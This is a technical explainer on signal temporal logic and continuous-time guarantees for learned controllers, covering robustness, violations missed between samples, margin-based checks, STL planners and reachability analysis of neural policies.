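# Temporal logic guarantees over continuous trajectories for learned controllers

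## What the specification says and what sampling misses

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the position of a robot or the voltage in a circuit. Engineers use it to state conditions like "never enter this region, and reach that one within ten seconds" precisely enough for a computer to check whether a motion meets them, or to plan one that does. Most such checks cover only a finite list of times, so a motion can pass the check and still break the requirement between those times.

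A controlled system has a state x(t), a list of numbers such as positions and velocities, and an input u(t), such as motor torques, which a controller chooses. A differential equation ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)) determines how the state changes under a given input, and the system's trajectory is its state as a function of time. A neural network used as a controller (a neural policy) runs on a digital computer and updates at discrete times. At each update, it reads the state or an observation such as a camera image and computes an output, which the hardware typically holds constant until the next update (a zero-order hold). Some neural policies output a whole planned motion instead of a single input. In both cases, the system moves continuously while the network computes only at separate instants.

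### From programs to signals

STL descends from a logic for computer programs. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) models a program as a set of states, an initial state, and a relation between each state and its possible successors, so an execution is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The paper concentrates on two kinds of property. An invariance holds in every state of every execution, such as the property that two processes are never in their critical sections together. An eventuality links two situations in time, such as the property that whenever a user program requests a resource, the operating system later grants it. Pnueli raised but set aside the question of whether the grant comes after 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds. He thought the framework general enough for robots and even biological systems, provided that they evolve in discrete steps. Programs meet this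 condition because nothing happens between one step and the next.

Linear temporal logic grew out of this work. In 1990, Koymans proposed metric temporal logic, which specifies delays by attaching a time interval to each temporal operator. Over real-valued time, if a logic can express exact delays, such as "a q follows every p exactly 5 time units later", no algorithm can decide in general whether any behaviour satisfies a given formula. Alur, Feder and Henzinger, in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, whose first version dates from 1991, restored decidability by banning intervals that consist of a single point. The resulting logic, metric interval temporal logic (MITL), can still require a delay between 4.9 and 5.1 units, or within a narrower range, but not an exact delay. Its formulas have a truth value at every real-numbered instant, and it has no "next step" operator because a dense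 time line has no next instant.

The basic statements of MITL are propositions, plainly true or false. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, took a bounded subset of MITL and added a fixed mapping from real-valued signals to propositions, and this was the first version of STL. A later overview by the same pair, Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, has a good example of what the language can express. A signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", that becomes

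G ( |x| < 6 ∧ ( trigger rises → F≤600 G≤300 ( |x| < 1 ) ) )

The nesting also determines how long the signal must be. Checking the inner part for a single rise of the trigger may take 900 time units of data, 600 for the drop and 300 for the stay.

### Syntax, truth and robustness

The grammar of STL is short. In the form that Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, give, a formula φ is one of five things:

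φ ::= ⊤ | μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

Here ⊤ is the formula that is always true, and μ is a predicate, a condition g(x(t)) ≥ 0 on the state, such as "at least 0.3 m from the wall". The grammar also has negation, conjunction, and a timed "until", whose interval from a to b is measured from the current time. The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually", F[a,b] φ, is ⊤ U[a,b] φ. "Always", G[a,b] φ, is ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, which means φ never fails in the interval. "Or" and "implies" are defined from negation and conjunction, and the subscript in F≤c and G≤c stands for the interval from 0 to c.

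At each time t, a formula φ has a truth value and a robustness ρ(φ, t), which measures by how much the signal satisfies or violates φ.

| Formula | True at time t when | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| μ | g(x(t)) ≥ 0 | g(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | both are true at t | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | at least one is true at t | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
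| G[a,b] φ | φ is true at every t′ from t+a to t+b | minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over those t′ |
| F[a,b] φ | φ is true at some t′ from t+a to t+b | maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over those t′ |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ is true at some t₁ from t+a to t+b, and φ₁ at every t₂ from t to t₁ | maximum over t₁ of: the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t₁) and the minimum of ρ(φ₁, t₂) over those t₂ |

The entry for "until" is easier to read from the inside out. The score of a candidate switching time t₁ is the smaller of the robustness of φ₂ at t₁ and the lowest robustness of φ₁ from t to t₁. The robustness of the whole formula is the highest score among the candidates. Definitions differ at the endpoints. The table requires φ₁ to hold at the moment of the switch, whereas Maler and Ničković require it only strictly between t and t₁. "Stay undocked until docked" therefore cannot be satisfied under the table's definition but can be under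 theirs.

A formula is true when its robustness is positive and false when its robustness is negative. Suppose the robustness of each predicate is the signed distance from the state to the edge of the set where the predicate holds. For this case, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) proved in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* that if a signal has robustness ε ≠ 0, every other signal that stays within |ε| of it at all times gives the formula the same truth value. |ε| is then the radius of a tube around the signal, in metres if the state is in metres. With an arbitrary g, only the sign keeps its meaning, because multiplying g by ten multiplies the robustness by ten without making the motion any safer.

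The tube can be narrower than it needs to be. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 forever, and the specification requires that at every moment it lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move by up to 2 before violating this, but the robustness formula gives 1 because it scores each range separately and keeps the higher score. A robustness of exactly zero doesn't show whether the specification is satisfied, because a state on the boundary of a set is at distance zero whether or not the boundary belongs to the set.

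All these definitions apply to a single signal and assume that its value is known at every instant of the relevant interval, whereas sampling gives the value only at discrete times.

### Between the samples

Take a point that moves along a straight line at 2 m/s, so that its position after t seconds is 2t metres. A round obstacle of radius 0.3 m has its centre on the line, at 1.5 m. The requirement is to stay out of it for the first second:

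G≤1 ( |x − 1.5| − 0.3 ≥ 0 )

A computer records the point's position every 0.5 s and gets 0, 1 and 2 m. Those positions are 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2 m from the edge of the obstacle, so the sampled robustness is +0.2 m. But the point enters the obstacle at 0.6 s, crosses its centre at 0.75 s and comes out at 0.9 s, so the true robustness is −0.3 m. This is an inter-sample violation, a breach that occurs only between sampled times.

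The samples miss the obstacle because the point moves 1 m between them and the obstacle is only 0.6 m across. Sampling faster helps in this instance, since any step shorter than 0.3 s must put a sample inside. (A step of exactly 0.3 s puts samples on the two edges, at 0.6 and 0.9 s, so the robustness is zero, which is uninformative.) But if the obstacle's radius is reduced to 5 cm, even a step of 0.1 s misses it, with samples on either side at 1.4 and 1.6 m.

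No calculation that uses only these three samples can distinguish the safe motion from the unsafe one. Suppose a second point leaves the line after 1 m, goes around the obstacle, and returns to the line at 2 m by the end of that second. It produces the same samples as the first point but never touches the obstacle. Any repair therefore needs some information about how the point can move between samples. A bound on its speed is enough, because it gives a safety margin at each sample. The exact formula of the curve also works, if the curve is of a kind that a finite list of points can enclose.

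Sampling also errs in the other direction. Turn the obstacle into a target, and require that the point be inside it at some time in the first second:

F≤1 ( 0.3 − |x − 1.5| ≥ 0 )

The motion satisfies this specification with robustness +0.3 m, but the samples give −0.2 m, so a sampled check rejects a valid trajectory. Uzun and Açıkmeşe point out that, for a planner, this error harms plan quality more than safety, because a method that counts only grid times must needlessly bend or slow the motion until a grid time falls inside the target.

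Sampling can overestimate the score of "always" but never underestimate it, because the minimum over a few instants is never lower than the minimum over all of them. The reverse holds for "eventually", which takes a maximum. "Until" combines a maximum and a minimum, so sampling can err in either direction. For example, "stay out of the obstacle until past 1.9 m", with a deadline of one second, scores +0.1 m on the samples but −0.3 m on the full trajectory. "Stay short of 3 m until inside the target" scores −0.2 m on the samples but +0.3 m on the full trajectory.

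The worst case is a specification whose time interval contains no samples. Fainekos and Pappas note that "always p, between times 1 and 2" counts as true for any signal if no sample falls between 1 and 2. In the running example, suppose the specification requires the point to stay clear of the obstacle from 0.65 to 0.85 s. The point is inside the obstacle for that entire interval, but the samples at 0.5 and 1 s both fall outside the interval. The minimum is then taken over an empty set, so the robustness is plus infinity by convention.

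Logicians call the two readings of a formula pointwise semantics, where time ranges only over the observed instants, and continuous semantics, where it ranges over all instants. The two can also disagree outside robotics and for signals that are not real-valued. *Timed Temporal Logics* (Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a system that starts in state *a* and jumps to state *c* at time 3.2, observed only at the start and at the jump. The formula "within 2 time units there is a moment from which *c* eventually follows" is true under continuous semantics, because time 1 is such a moment. It is false under pointwise semantics, because the only later observation comes at 3.2, which is too late. The semantics also disagree on "not *a*, until *c*", where "not *a*" must hold strictly between the start and the jump. This formula is true pointwise because there are no observations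 in that interval, but false under continuous semantics because the system is in *a* the whole time.

*Efficient Automata-based Planning and Control under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* reported in 2019 that a tool existed to translate MITL formulas into timed automata under pointwise semantics, but none existed for continuous semantics. It also stated that satisfying a formula under pointwise semantics did not guarantee satisfying it in continuous time.

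### Sound and complete

A check is sound if it never accepts a trajectory that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects one that satisfies it. With exact measurements, the sampled check for a plain "always" over a predicate is complete but unsound, because a trajectory that is safe at every instant is safe at the sampled ones, but one that is safe at the sampled instants may be unsafe between them. For a plain "eventually", the check is sound but incomplete. When a formula nests one operator inside the other, as in the circuit example above, neither property is guaranteed.

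For safety, soundness is the property to require. But a check that rejects every trajectory is trivially sound, so a sound method should be judged by how many good trajectories it rejects.

The meanings of "sound" and "complete" also depend on the semantics used, and papers differ in which they use. Uzun and Açıkmeşe describe an earlier smooth version of robustness as sound and complete, which is correct for discrete-time STL. Applied to the three samples of the running example, it would give the same verdict as sampling, that the point is safe. For a moving system, soundness must be judged against continuous-time satisfaction, which covers every instant.

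### What a guarantee can be about

Even a sound check at every instant covers only the trajectory it examined. Maler and Ničković say that monitoring, which checks simulated behaviours one by one, catches faults but does not guarantee that the system is correct. Claims of "continuous-time guarantees" apply to quite different objects, so it matters which one a given claim covers.

The guarantee may apply to a planned curve, which the planner has fully specified as a function of time. In that case, the guarantee is that the curve satisfies φ at every instant. It requires no assumptions about a vehicle and doesn't cover a vehicle's motion. Suppose the curve passes 0.1 m from an obstacle at its closest point, and the robot follows the curve to within 0.15 m. The robot may still hit the obstacle, even though the guarantee on the curve is correct.

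The guarantee may instead apply to the closed-loop system, which is the physical system together with its controller. It then covers the trajectory that actually results, usually for every starting state in some set and every disturbance up to some size. Proving it requires a model of the dynamics, a bound on the disturbances, and an account of what happens between controller updates. Robustness is one way to extend a guarantee from the plan to the motion. If a planned curve has robustness ε in the sense of Fainekos and Pappas, and the system stays within some δ < ε of it at all times, the system satisfies the specification too, so the difficulty lies in proving the bound δ.

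A neural policy maps each observation to a control input or a planned motion, so it can produce infinitely many trajectories, one for each situation it may encounter. A guarantee for the policy must establish that the resulting curve, or more ambitiously the resulting motion, satisfies φ for every input in a stated set. Running the policy from ten thousand starting positions does not establish this, even with a perfect check of every trajectory at every instant. This still samples the inputs, and a violation can lie between two tested inputs just as it can lie between two sampled times. Ruling that out requires a bound on how much the outcome can change from one tested input to the next. The guarantee also assumes that inputs stay within the stated set. That set may be a range for each variable if the policy reads positions and velocities, but it is much less clear how to define it for camera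 images.

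## Checking samples with a margin

A limit on how fast the state can move is enough to turn samples into a statement about every instant. Suppose that a predicate g has Lipschitz constant L, which means that g changes by at most L times the distance the state moves, and that the state's speed never exceeds v. If the samples are Δ apart and include both ends of the interval, every instant t is within Δ/2 of some sampled time tₖ. The state moves at most vΔ/2 between the two, so

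g(x(t)) ≥ g(x(tₖ)) − LvΔ/2

When every sampled value of g is at least LvΔ/2, "always g ≥ 0" holds at every instant.

In the running example, the predicate is the distance to the obstacle's edge, so L = 1. With a speed of 2 m/s and samples every 0.5 s, the margin is 1 × 2 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.5 m. The sampled robustness is 0.2 m, which is below the margin, so the check gives no certificate. This is correct because the point passes through the obstacle. A smaller margin would not be sound in general. Between 0.5 s and 0.75 s, the point moves from 0.2 m outside the edge to 0.3 m inside it, a change equal to the full 0.5 m margin.

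The check also rejects safe motions. The detour that gives the same three samples is at least 1.19 m long and must be completed in half a second, so v must be about 2.4 m/s or more, and the margin rises to 0.59 m. Faster sampling helps, but the required sampling rate rises as the clearance shrinks. At 2 m/s, a motion that stays 20 cm clear of the obstacle needs a step of at most 0.2 s, while a clearance of 1 cm requires at most 0.01 s.

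### Whole formulas and their time intervals

The derivation above covers a single "always". Fainekos and Pappas (2007) extended the idea to every MITL formula in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* and included the theorem in their 2009 paper on robustness. They use a function E, where E(s) is the furthest the state can move in any time span of length s. With a speed limit v, E(s) = vs. Each predicate is scored by signed distance, and Δ is the longest gap between samples. If the formula, with its time intervals suitably adjusted, has sampled robustness greater than E(Δ), the continuous signal satisfies the original formula.

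This margin is a full step of movement, which is 1 m in the running example, where the simple derivation needed 0.5 m. The proof works from the inside of the formula outwards, showing that a subformula that passes at one sample by more than the margin holds at every instant within one step of that sample. "Until" needs the full step because their definition of "φ₁ until φ₂" checks φ₁ only up to the last sample before the switch, so that one check has to cover the whole gap up to the switch. Because all operators are treated alike, even a plain "eventually" must clear the margin, although a single sample inside the target already proves the visit.

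The time intervals need adjusting because a nested formula must also hold between samples. For example, the requirement might be "at every moment, the robot reaches the charger within 2 s", with samples every 0.5 s. A visit at 5 s satisfies the inner requirement at the 3 s sample, but it is too late for 2.75 s, where the deadline is 4.75 s. The theorem therefore uses a shorter interval for "eventually", cutting one step from each end so that [0, 2] becomes [0.5, 1.5]. The inner requirement then holds at the 3 s sample only if there is a visit between 3.5 and 4.5 s, and any such visit is in time for every instant from 2.5 to 3.5 s.

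For "always", the check widens the interval by one sampling step at each end to include the nearest samples outside it. This fixes the case of "stay clear from 0.65 to 0.85 s", which scored plus infinity because its interval contained no samples. The widened interval runs from 0.15 to 1.35 s and includes the samples at 0.5 and 1 s, so the score drops to 0.2 m and does not meet the margin.

Shrinking the intervals also limits how long the sampling step Δ can be. An interval of length ℓ shrinks to ℓ − 2Δ, which must still be longer than Δ to guarantee that it contains a sample. This holds when the step is less than a third of the formula's shortest interval. No step is short enough for a single-point interval, so the theorem is limited to MITL, which excludes such intervals. The recording must also be longer than the time span the formula covers, or a late interval could contain no samples.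 Fainekos and Pappas also treat signals sampled at a constant rate, with formulas whose time bounds are all multiples of the step. Samples then fall on the ends of every interval, so even a single-point interval contains one.

The 2007 paper works through examples that include these:

| Signal | Requirement | Step | E(Δ) | Sampled robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin t + sin 2t | after any value of at least 1.5, a value of −1 or less between π and 2π later | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7428 |
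| the same, with noise of up to 0.1 | stay within ±4, and drop to 0 or below between 3π and 4π | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.7372 |
| output of a system with saturating feedback | enter the band ±0.25 between 6 and 8 s, then stay for 10 s | 0.045 | 0.2182 | 0.2372 |

All of them pass, the last two narrowly. In the feedback example, the robustness cannot exceed 0.25, the half-width of the band. The bound on the signal's speed is about 4.85 per second, so with a step above roughly 0.05 s the test would fail for every trajectory, even one that settled at zero. A failed test leaves open whether the continuous trajectory satisfies the formula. Fainekos and Pappas suggest using a smaller step, or a monitor that adapts its step to the current robustness.

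The guarantee depends on E being a true bound. For the feedback system, E is derived from the equations by enclosing the state in an ellipsoid that it cannot leave and finding the largest speed there. When no formula for the signal is available, the method also allows the Lipschitz constant to be estimated from sampled values, but this weakens the guarantee considerably because the estimate would miss a fast excursion between samples. The feedback example also ignores simulation error.

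The theorem applies to one recorded signal, regardless of what produced it. It therefore covers a neural policy's trajectory as long as the physical system has a known speed limit, which the motors may impose whatever the network computes. But because the theorem covers only one signal, each run needs its own check.

Some recent work on monitoring replaces the margin with an assumption. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines a version of STL over the ticks of a program and proves it equivalent to continuous-time STL under the Signal Invariance Hypothesis. The paper lists the need for robustness margins as a drawback of the older theorem. But the hypothesis has to supply the information that the samples lack, and an engineer still has to establish that it holds for the system being checked.

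Kenwright, Roop and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL*, compile signal temporal logic (STL) formulas into monitors that run in step with the controller's code. The relation between the continuous signal and its samples is outside the paper's scope. In one case study, a car must stay at least 6 m behind another, and it brakes to a stop 6 m away. The requirement holds at every tick, but its robustness is zero in the final state, so a check with any positive margin would reject the run.

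### Planning on samples

Violations between samples are a greater risk for a planner than for a monitor, because the planner chooses the trajectory. Of the trajectories that satisfy the specification at every sample, the one that best meets the planner's objective may cut through an obstacle between samples.

Raman, Donzé and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2014), used mixed-integer programming for sampled STL. This is optimisation in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The encoding is easiest to see on the running example. The position xₖ at sample k must be at most 1.2 m or at least 1.8 m. The planner introduces binary variables pₖ and qₖ and a constant M larger than any distance in the problem, and requires

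xₖ ≤ 1.2 + M(1 − pₖ),  xₖ ≥ 1.8 − M(1 − qₖ),  pₖ + qₖ ≥ 1

If pₖ = 1, the point must be left of the obstacle, and if pₖ = 0, the first inequality is too slack to have any effect. "Always" imposes these conditions at every sample. "Eventually" uses one binary variable per sample, which can equal 1 only if the point is in the target at that sample, and requires the variables to sum to at least 1. Nested formulas add more variables for their subformulas. With linear dynamics and linear predicates, a solver that runs to completion finds the best plan or proves that no plan exists, so the method is sound and complete for the sampled problem.

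Checking samples becomes sound for continuous time if the planner also caps the speed at v and tightens each predicate by LvΔ/2. In the running example, the planner must keep every sample at least 0.5 m from the obstacle, so it cannot use any corridor narrower than vΔ = 1 m. Halving the step halves the margin but doubles the number of binary variables, which squares the number of 0–1 combinations the solver may have to examine in the worst case.

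*Fly-by-Logic* (Pant, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) builds such bounds into a planner for fleets of drones. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) describes the planner as choosing a sparse sequence of waypoints that must satisfy a stricter version of the specification at the sampled times. Bounds on how far the motion can deviate between samples extend the guarantee to every instant, and a hierarchy of tracking controllers makes the drones follow the planned trajectory. The guarantee is meant to cover the drones' actual motion, so it also depends on the controllers tracking as well as the design assumes. Uzun and Açıkmeşe object that this approach is conservative and relies on platform-specific assumptions. The objection about conservatism applies to any method with a margin.

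### Smooth robustness on the integrator's grid

Uzun and Açıkmeşe wanted to avoid both the binary variables and the margin. Optimisers that follow gradients are fast, but they work poorly on ordinary robustness because a minimum depends on a single sample at a time, and changing any other sample has no effect on the score. Many smooth substitutes for the minimum are only approximate, so their sign can be wrong. Generalized mean-based smooth robustness gets the sign right. For n values y₁, …, yₙ that must all be non-negative, the score is

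h(y) = √( (cⁿ + ∏ max(0, yᵢ)²)^(1/n) ) − √( c + (1/n) ∑ min(0, yᵢ)² )

where c is a small positive constant. If every yᵢ is non-negative, the second root equals √c and the first is at least √c, so h ≥ 0. If any yᵢ is negative, the product is zero, the first root falls to √c, and the second is larger than √c, so h < 0. "Or" is the same formula with the signs reversed. The gradient reaches every relevant value, with the most weight on the smallest margins when the condition holds and on the largest violations when it fails.

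The score h is not a distance, though, so comparing it with the margin LvΔ/2 would be a mistake. With c = 0.005, for example, sampled clearances of 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2 m give h ≈ 0.29, which is more than the smallest clearance. To include the margin, a planner has to subtract it inside the predicate by requiring g − LvΔ/2 ≥ 0.

*Smooth and Exact Parameterization* applies this score to a finer grid. The optimiser chooses the state and the thrust at K nodes, with thrust varying linearly between them. A numerical integrator then computes the motion from each node to the next in N small steps. The method evaluates the formula on the states at the ends of these steps, called subnodes, which the integrator already computes.

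Their example is a quadrotor, modelled as a point mass, that must stay below 5 m/s until it reaches a charging station of radius 0.2 m, and below 10 m/s throughout. With K = 5 and N = 10, the 10.76 s flight has 41 subnodes. On a laptop, the solver needed 10 iterations, with 15.35 ms for the optimisation problems and 0.97 ms for integration and formula evaluation.

Uzun and Açıkmeşe claim that the method guarantees continuous-time satisfaction of "always" predicates and is sound and complete up to the accuracy of the numerical integration. But they define "always" only over the subnodes. Integration accuracy is therefore the wrong measure of the remaining error, as the quadrotor example shows. Thrust is linear in time between nodes, so position is a cubic polynomial, which their fourth-order Runge–Kutta integrator reproduces exactly, apart from rounding. Yet the subnodes are 0.27 s apart,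 so at 10 m/s the drone covers 2.7 m between them. The method samples more finely but doesn't bound what happens between samples. A sound version would need a margin of about 1.35 m to avoid an obstacle at that speed and spacing.

Some of the constraints in the example do hold at every instant, for a different reason. The limit on thrust magnitude defines a ball, and a straight line between two points in a ball stays inside it, so checking the thrust at the nodes is enough. Checking the speed limit at the nodes is not enough, because velocity follows a curve between them. A subnode inside the charging station does prove that the drone visited it. But at 5 m/s the drone crosses the station in at most 0.08 s, so the plan must either slow the drone or time a subnode to fall inside the station, and sampled "eventually" is still somewhat conservative.

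### Temporal operators as extra states

The second method, in the paper on successive convexification, replaces sums over samples with integrals over time. Uzun and Açıkmeşe add states to the system whose only purpose is to accumulate these integrals, so the integrator computes them along with the motion. For "always g ≥ 0" over an interval of length T, the extra states end at

ξ = (1/T) ∫ min(0, g)² dt

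η = exp( (1/T) ∫ ln( max(0, g)² + ε ) dt )

and the score is √(c + η) − √(c + ξ). The state ξ accumulates violations, and if g is continuous, ξ is zero only when g ≥ 0 at every instant. The state η is the continuous counterpart of the product in h. Its small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when g is zero or negative.

With that constant, the sign of the score is no longer an exact test of whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. In the discrete formula, one violated sample makes the whole product zero, whereas here a short violation only reduces η. In the running example, the point spends 0.3 s inside the obstacle, which gives ξ = 0.009. With ε = 10⁻⁴, η is about 0.0145, so the score is positive and the formula accepts a trajectory through the obstacle's centre. With ε = 10⁻⁶, it rejects the trajectory. But if the obstacle's radius were only 5 cm, rejection would require ε to be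 below 10⁻⁷².

For a fixed ε, the score for "always" is therefore complete but unsound, while the score for "eventually" is sound but incomplete. Plain sampling errs in the same directions. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the "eventually" score would reject the same pass through a target of that size. The paper acknowledges that the construction is only approximately exact, and recommends small buffers in the predicates and more weight on ξ. In the limit, one can drop η and drive ξ to zero, as the paper's own experiments do for "always" constraints.

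With ξ alone, a speed bound gives a usable certificate. If g dips to −d, cannot change faster than Lv, and the whole dip falls within the interval, the dip adds at least 2d³/(3Lv) to the integral of min(0, g)². A final integral of p therefore rules out any such dip deeper than (3Lvp/2)^(1/3). At 2 m/s, a solver that stops at p = 10⁻⁶ could allow a dip of up to 1.4 cm, which a buffer of that size in the predicate would cover.

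This assumes that the computed integral is correct. An integrator evaluates g at a finite number of instants, so it misses any violation that lies entirely between them. For this method, the phrase "up to the accuracy of the integration" covers such a miss, because it is an integration error. However, the paper gives no bound on that error, so it provides strong numerical evidence for the reported trajectories but no proof.

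The largest experiment uses a quadrotor model with 12 states and 32 nodes. The drone must pass through two moving waypoints of radius 0.5 m and then fly through three moving gaps between obstacles, each gap 2 m wide. The optimiser also chooses the duration, which started at 10 s and converged to 7.325 s. The drone reached the waypoints at about 2.26 and 3.11 s and the gaps at 3.79, 4.98 and 6.38 s. The nodes are 0.24 s apart on average, and at the permitted 20 m/s the drone could travel 4.7 m in that time, so checks at the nodes alone could easily miss obstacles 1 m thick. The result covers a single planned trajectory of the model, without wind or other disturbances, and a real drone would need a separate bound on its tracking error.

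## Enclosing every trajectory of a neural controller

The checks described so far cover one trajectory at a time, but a neural policy can produce infinitely many. Reachability analysis covers them all by computing a reachable tube, a set that contains every state the system can visit during a time interval, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbance. If the tube doesn't touch an obstacle, no trajectory can hit that obstacle at any time in the interval.

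The guarantee covers the closed-loop system from every starting state in a chosen set. It assumes a model of the dynamics, bounds on the disturbances, and access to the network's weights. Tools can rarely compute the exact tube of reachable states, so they compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains it. The extra states can cause false alarms but not missed violations.

### One control interval at a time

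Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, present a tool called DiffReach that shows how the computation works. With a zero-order hold, each control interval takes four steps:

1. Enclose all the states the system can be in at the update.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that set.
3. Propagate the dynamics through the whole control interval, with the input constant but anywhere within those bounds.
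4. Use the set at the end of the interval as the starting set for the next update.

A controller with a single neuron is enough to show the difficulty. In the running example, a point moves along a line and the obstacle begins at 1.2 m. The control input is the point's velocity, which the network computes from the position p as u = 2 max(0, 1 − p), with an update every 0.5 s. The point may start anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 m. No real trajectory reaches the obstacle, because a point that starts short of 1 m arrives at 1 m by the next update and stops, and a point that starts beyond 1 m never moves.

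Interval bound propagation bounds the network with the least computation, by passing a lower and an upper limit through each layer. Here 1 − p lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so u lies between 0 and 0.2 m/s. After half a second the position is between 0.9 and 1.2 m, and the upper limit already touches the obstacle. That limit rises by another 0.1 m at every update, so the bounds soon include a collision that cannot happen.

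The mistake is to combine the furthest position with the highest speed, when the network outputs 0.2 m/s only at 0.9 m. Linear bounds keep the connection between the two. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, encloses the network's output between two linear functions of its input. If a neuron's input z can lie anywhere from l < 0 to r > 0, then

rz/(r − l) ≤ max(0, z) ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l)

In the example these bounds are 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.05, with z = 1 − p, so 1 − p ≤ u ≤ 1.1 − p. The next position, p + 0.5u, is therefore between 0.5 + 0.5p and 0.55 + 0.5p. For the allowed starting positions, this range lies between 0.95 and 1.1 m. Repeating the calculation never raises the upper limit above 1.1 m, so the controller passes.

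CROWN normally allows the upper and lower functions to have different slopes. Shen and Chou force the slopes to be equal, as they are here, which makes the output a single linear function of the state plus an interval. They represent sets of states in the same form, so the analysis loses nothing when it passes between the physical system and the network. They report that earlier tools such as POLAR and CROWN-Reach convert the set to plain intervals before bounding the network, which discards the dependencies between variables.

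Both kinds of bound get looser as the input set grows. The looseness accumulates because the network's outputs affect its inputs at the next update, as Everett explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021). For networks built from max(0, z) neurons, mixed-integer programming can give exact answers, but the problem is NP-complete, and solving it often takes too long for networks of a useful size. A common way to tighten the bounds is to split the starting set into pieces, analyse each one, and take the union of the results. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, using eight pieces cut the volume of the computed set from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the run time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

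### The motion between updates

Step 3 is easy in the example because the velocity is constant between updates. For general dynamics, tools guess an enclosure and then prove that it is valid. Suppose ẋ = x, x starts at 1, and the step is 0.1 s. A tool guesses that x stays between 1 and 1.2. While x is in that range, its speed is at most 1.2, so it can rise by at most 0.12 during the step. It therefore cannot leave the guessed range, and the range from 1 to 1.12 is a valid enclosure for the whole step. Repeating the calculation with 1.12 as the upper bound tightens that bound to 1.112, while the true final value is about 1.105. A guess of 1 to 1.05 would fail the test, and the tool would enlarge it.

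DiffReach applies this test to Taylor models, each of which combines a polynomial in the starting state and time with an interval that covers the remaining error. It divides each control interval into shorter steps and treats the input as an extra state whose derivative is zero. The polynomials are linear, or linear with a few products of time and state, so that memory grows with the square of the number of states rather than with the cube, as it would for full quadratic polynomials.

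The enclosure for a whole step closes the inter-sample gap. In the running example, the samples at 0.5 and 1 s both miss the obstacle, but the set for the interval between them is the segment from 1 to 2 m, which contains the obstacle. The differential equation constrains the motion between samples more than a speed limit does. With only a speed limit, a point moving parallel to a wall needs the same margin as one heading straight for it. A tube follows the direction of motion, so a tight tube needs very little extra clearance when the point moves parallel to the wall.

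A tool gets this benefit only if it keeps the sets for whole intervals. DiffReach also has a discrete-time mode, which jumps from one step to the next. Shen and Chou's motion planner uses this mode with a learned model and checks its constraints only on the sets at the planning steps. This accounts for uncertainty about the state, but a trajectory could still violate a constraint between steps.

### Checking a formula on sets

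Showing that a tube stays clear of an obstacle proves one "always" formula. *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) shows how to check other STL formulas on reachable sets. (A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete jumps, such as a change of gear.) The method reduces the continuous-time problem to a discrete one without sampling, because each item in the discrete sequence is a set that covers either one instant or a whole interval.

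The method translates the STL formula into reachset temporal logic, whose basic statement is that every state in a given set satisfies a predicate. With time step Δt, the sets alternately cover instants and intervals: time 0, the interval from 0 to Δt, time Δt, and so on. The translated formula combines statements about these sets with "and" and "or". If the sets satisfy it, every trajectory inside them satisfies the original STL formula in continuous time. The check is sound but incomplete, because the sets can fail the translated formula even when every trajectory inside them satisfies the original.

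Testing the whole set of trajectories at each time is an exact check of "always" if the set is exact, because "every trajectory is safe at every time" means the same as "at every time, every trajectory is safe". For "eventually", the set test is stricter than the specification. The specification requires each trajectory to reach the target, possibly at different times, while the set test requires all of them to be inside it at the same time.

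Suppose that the point in the running example can start anywhere from 0 to 1 m and moves at 2 m/s, and the target runs from 1.2 to 1.8 m. Every trajectory enters the target within 0.6 s. But the set of possible positions at any moment is 1 m long, so it never fits inside the 0.6 m target. The system therefore fails the set test even though every trajectory succeeds, and a smaller time step or tighter tube would not change that.

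"Or" causes the same trouble. A checker can merge alternatives into a single region if they refer to the same instant, such as being left or right of an obstacle, but not if they refer to different times. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) gives an example with 1000 states, in which one variable must either stay above 0.07 from time 3 to 4 or drop below 0.07 at some time from 4 to 6. Every trajectory satisfies at least one alternative, but some satisfy only the first and others only the second, so neither holds for the whole set.

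Their solution is to record which starting states pass each test. They represent each set as a zonotope, which is a centre plus several fixed directions, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. Each starting state corresponds to particular values of the factors, and linear dynamics preserve that correspondence as the set moves. In the example with the 0.6 m target, the trajectories inside the target at 0.4 s are those that started between 0.4 and 1 m, and the trajectories inside at 0.6 s are those that started between 0 and 0.6 m. Together these ranges cover every start, so checking two instants proves that every trajectory is eventually inside the target.

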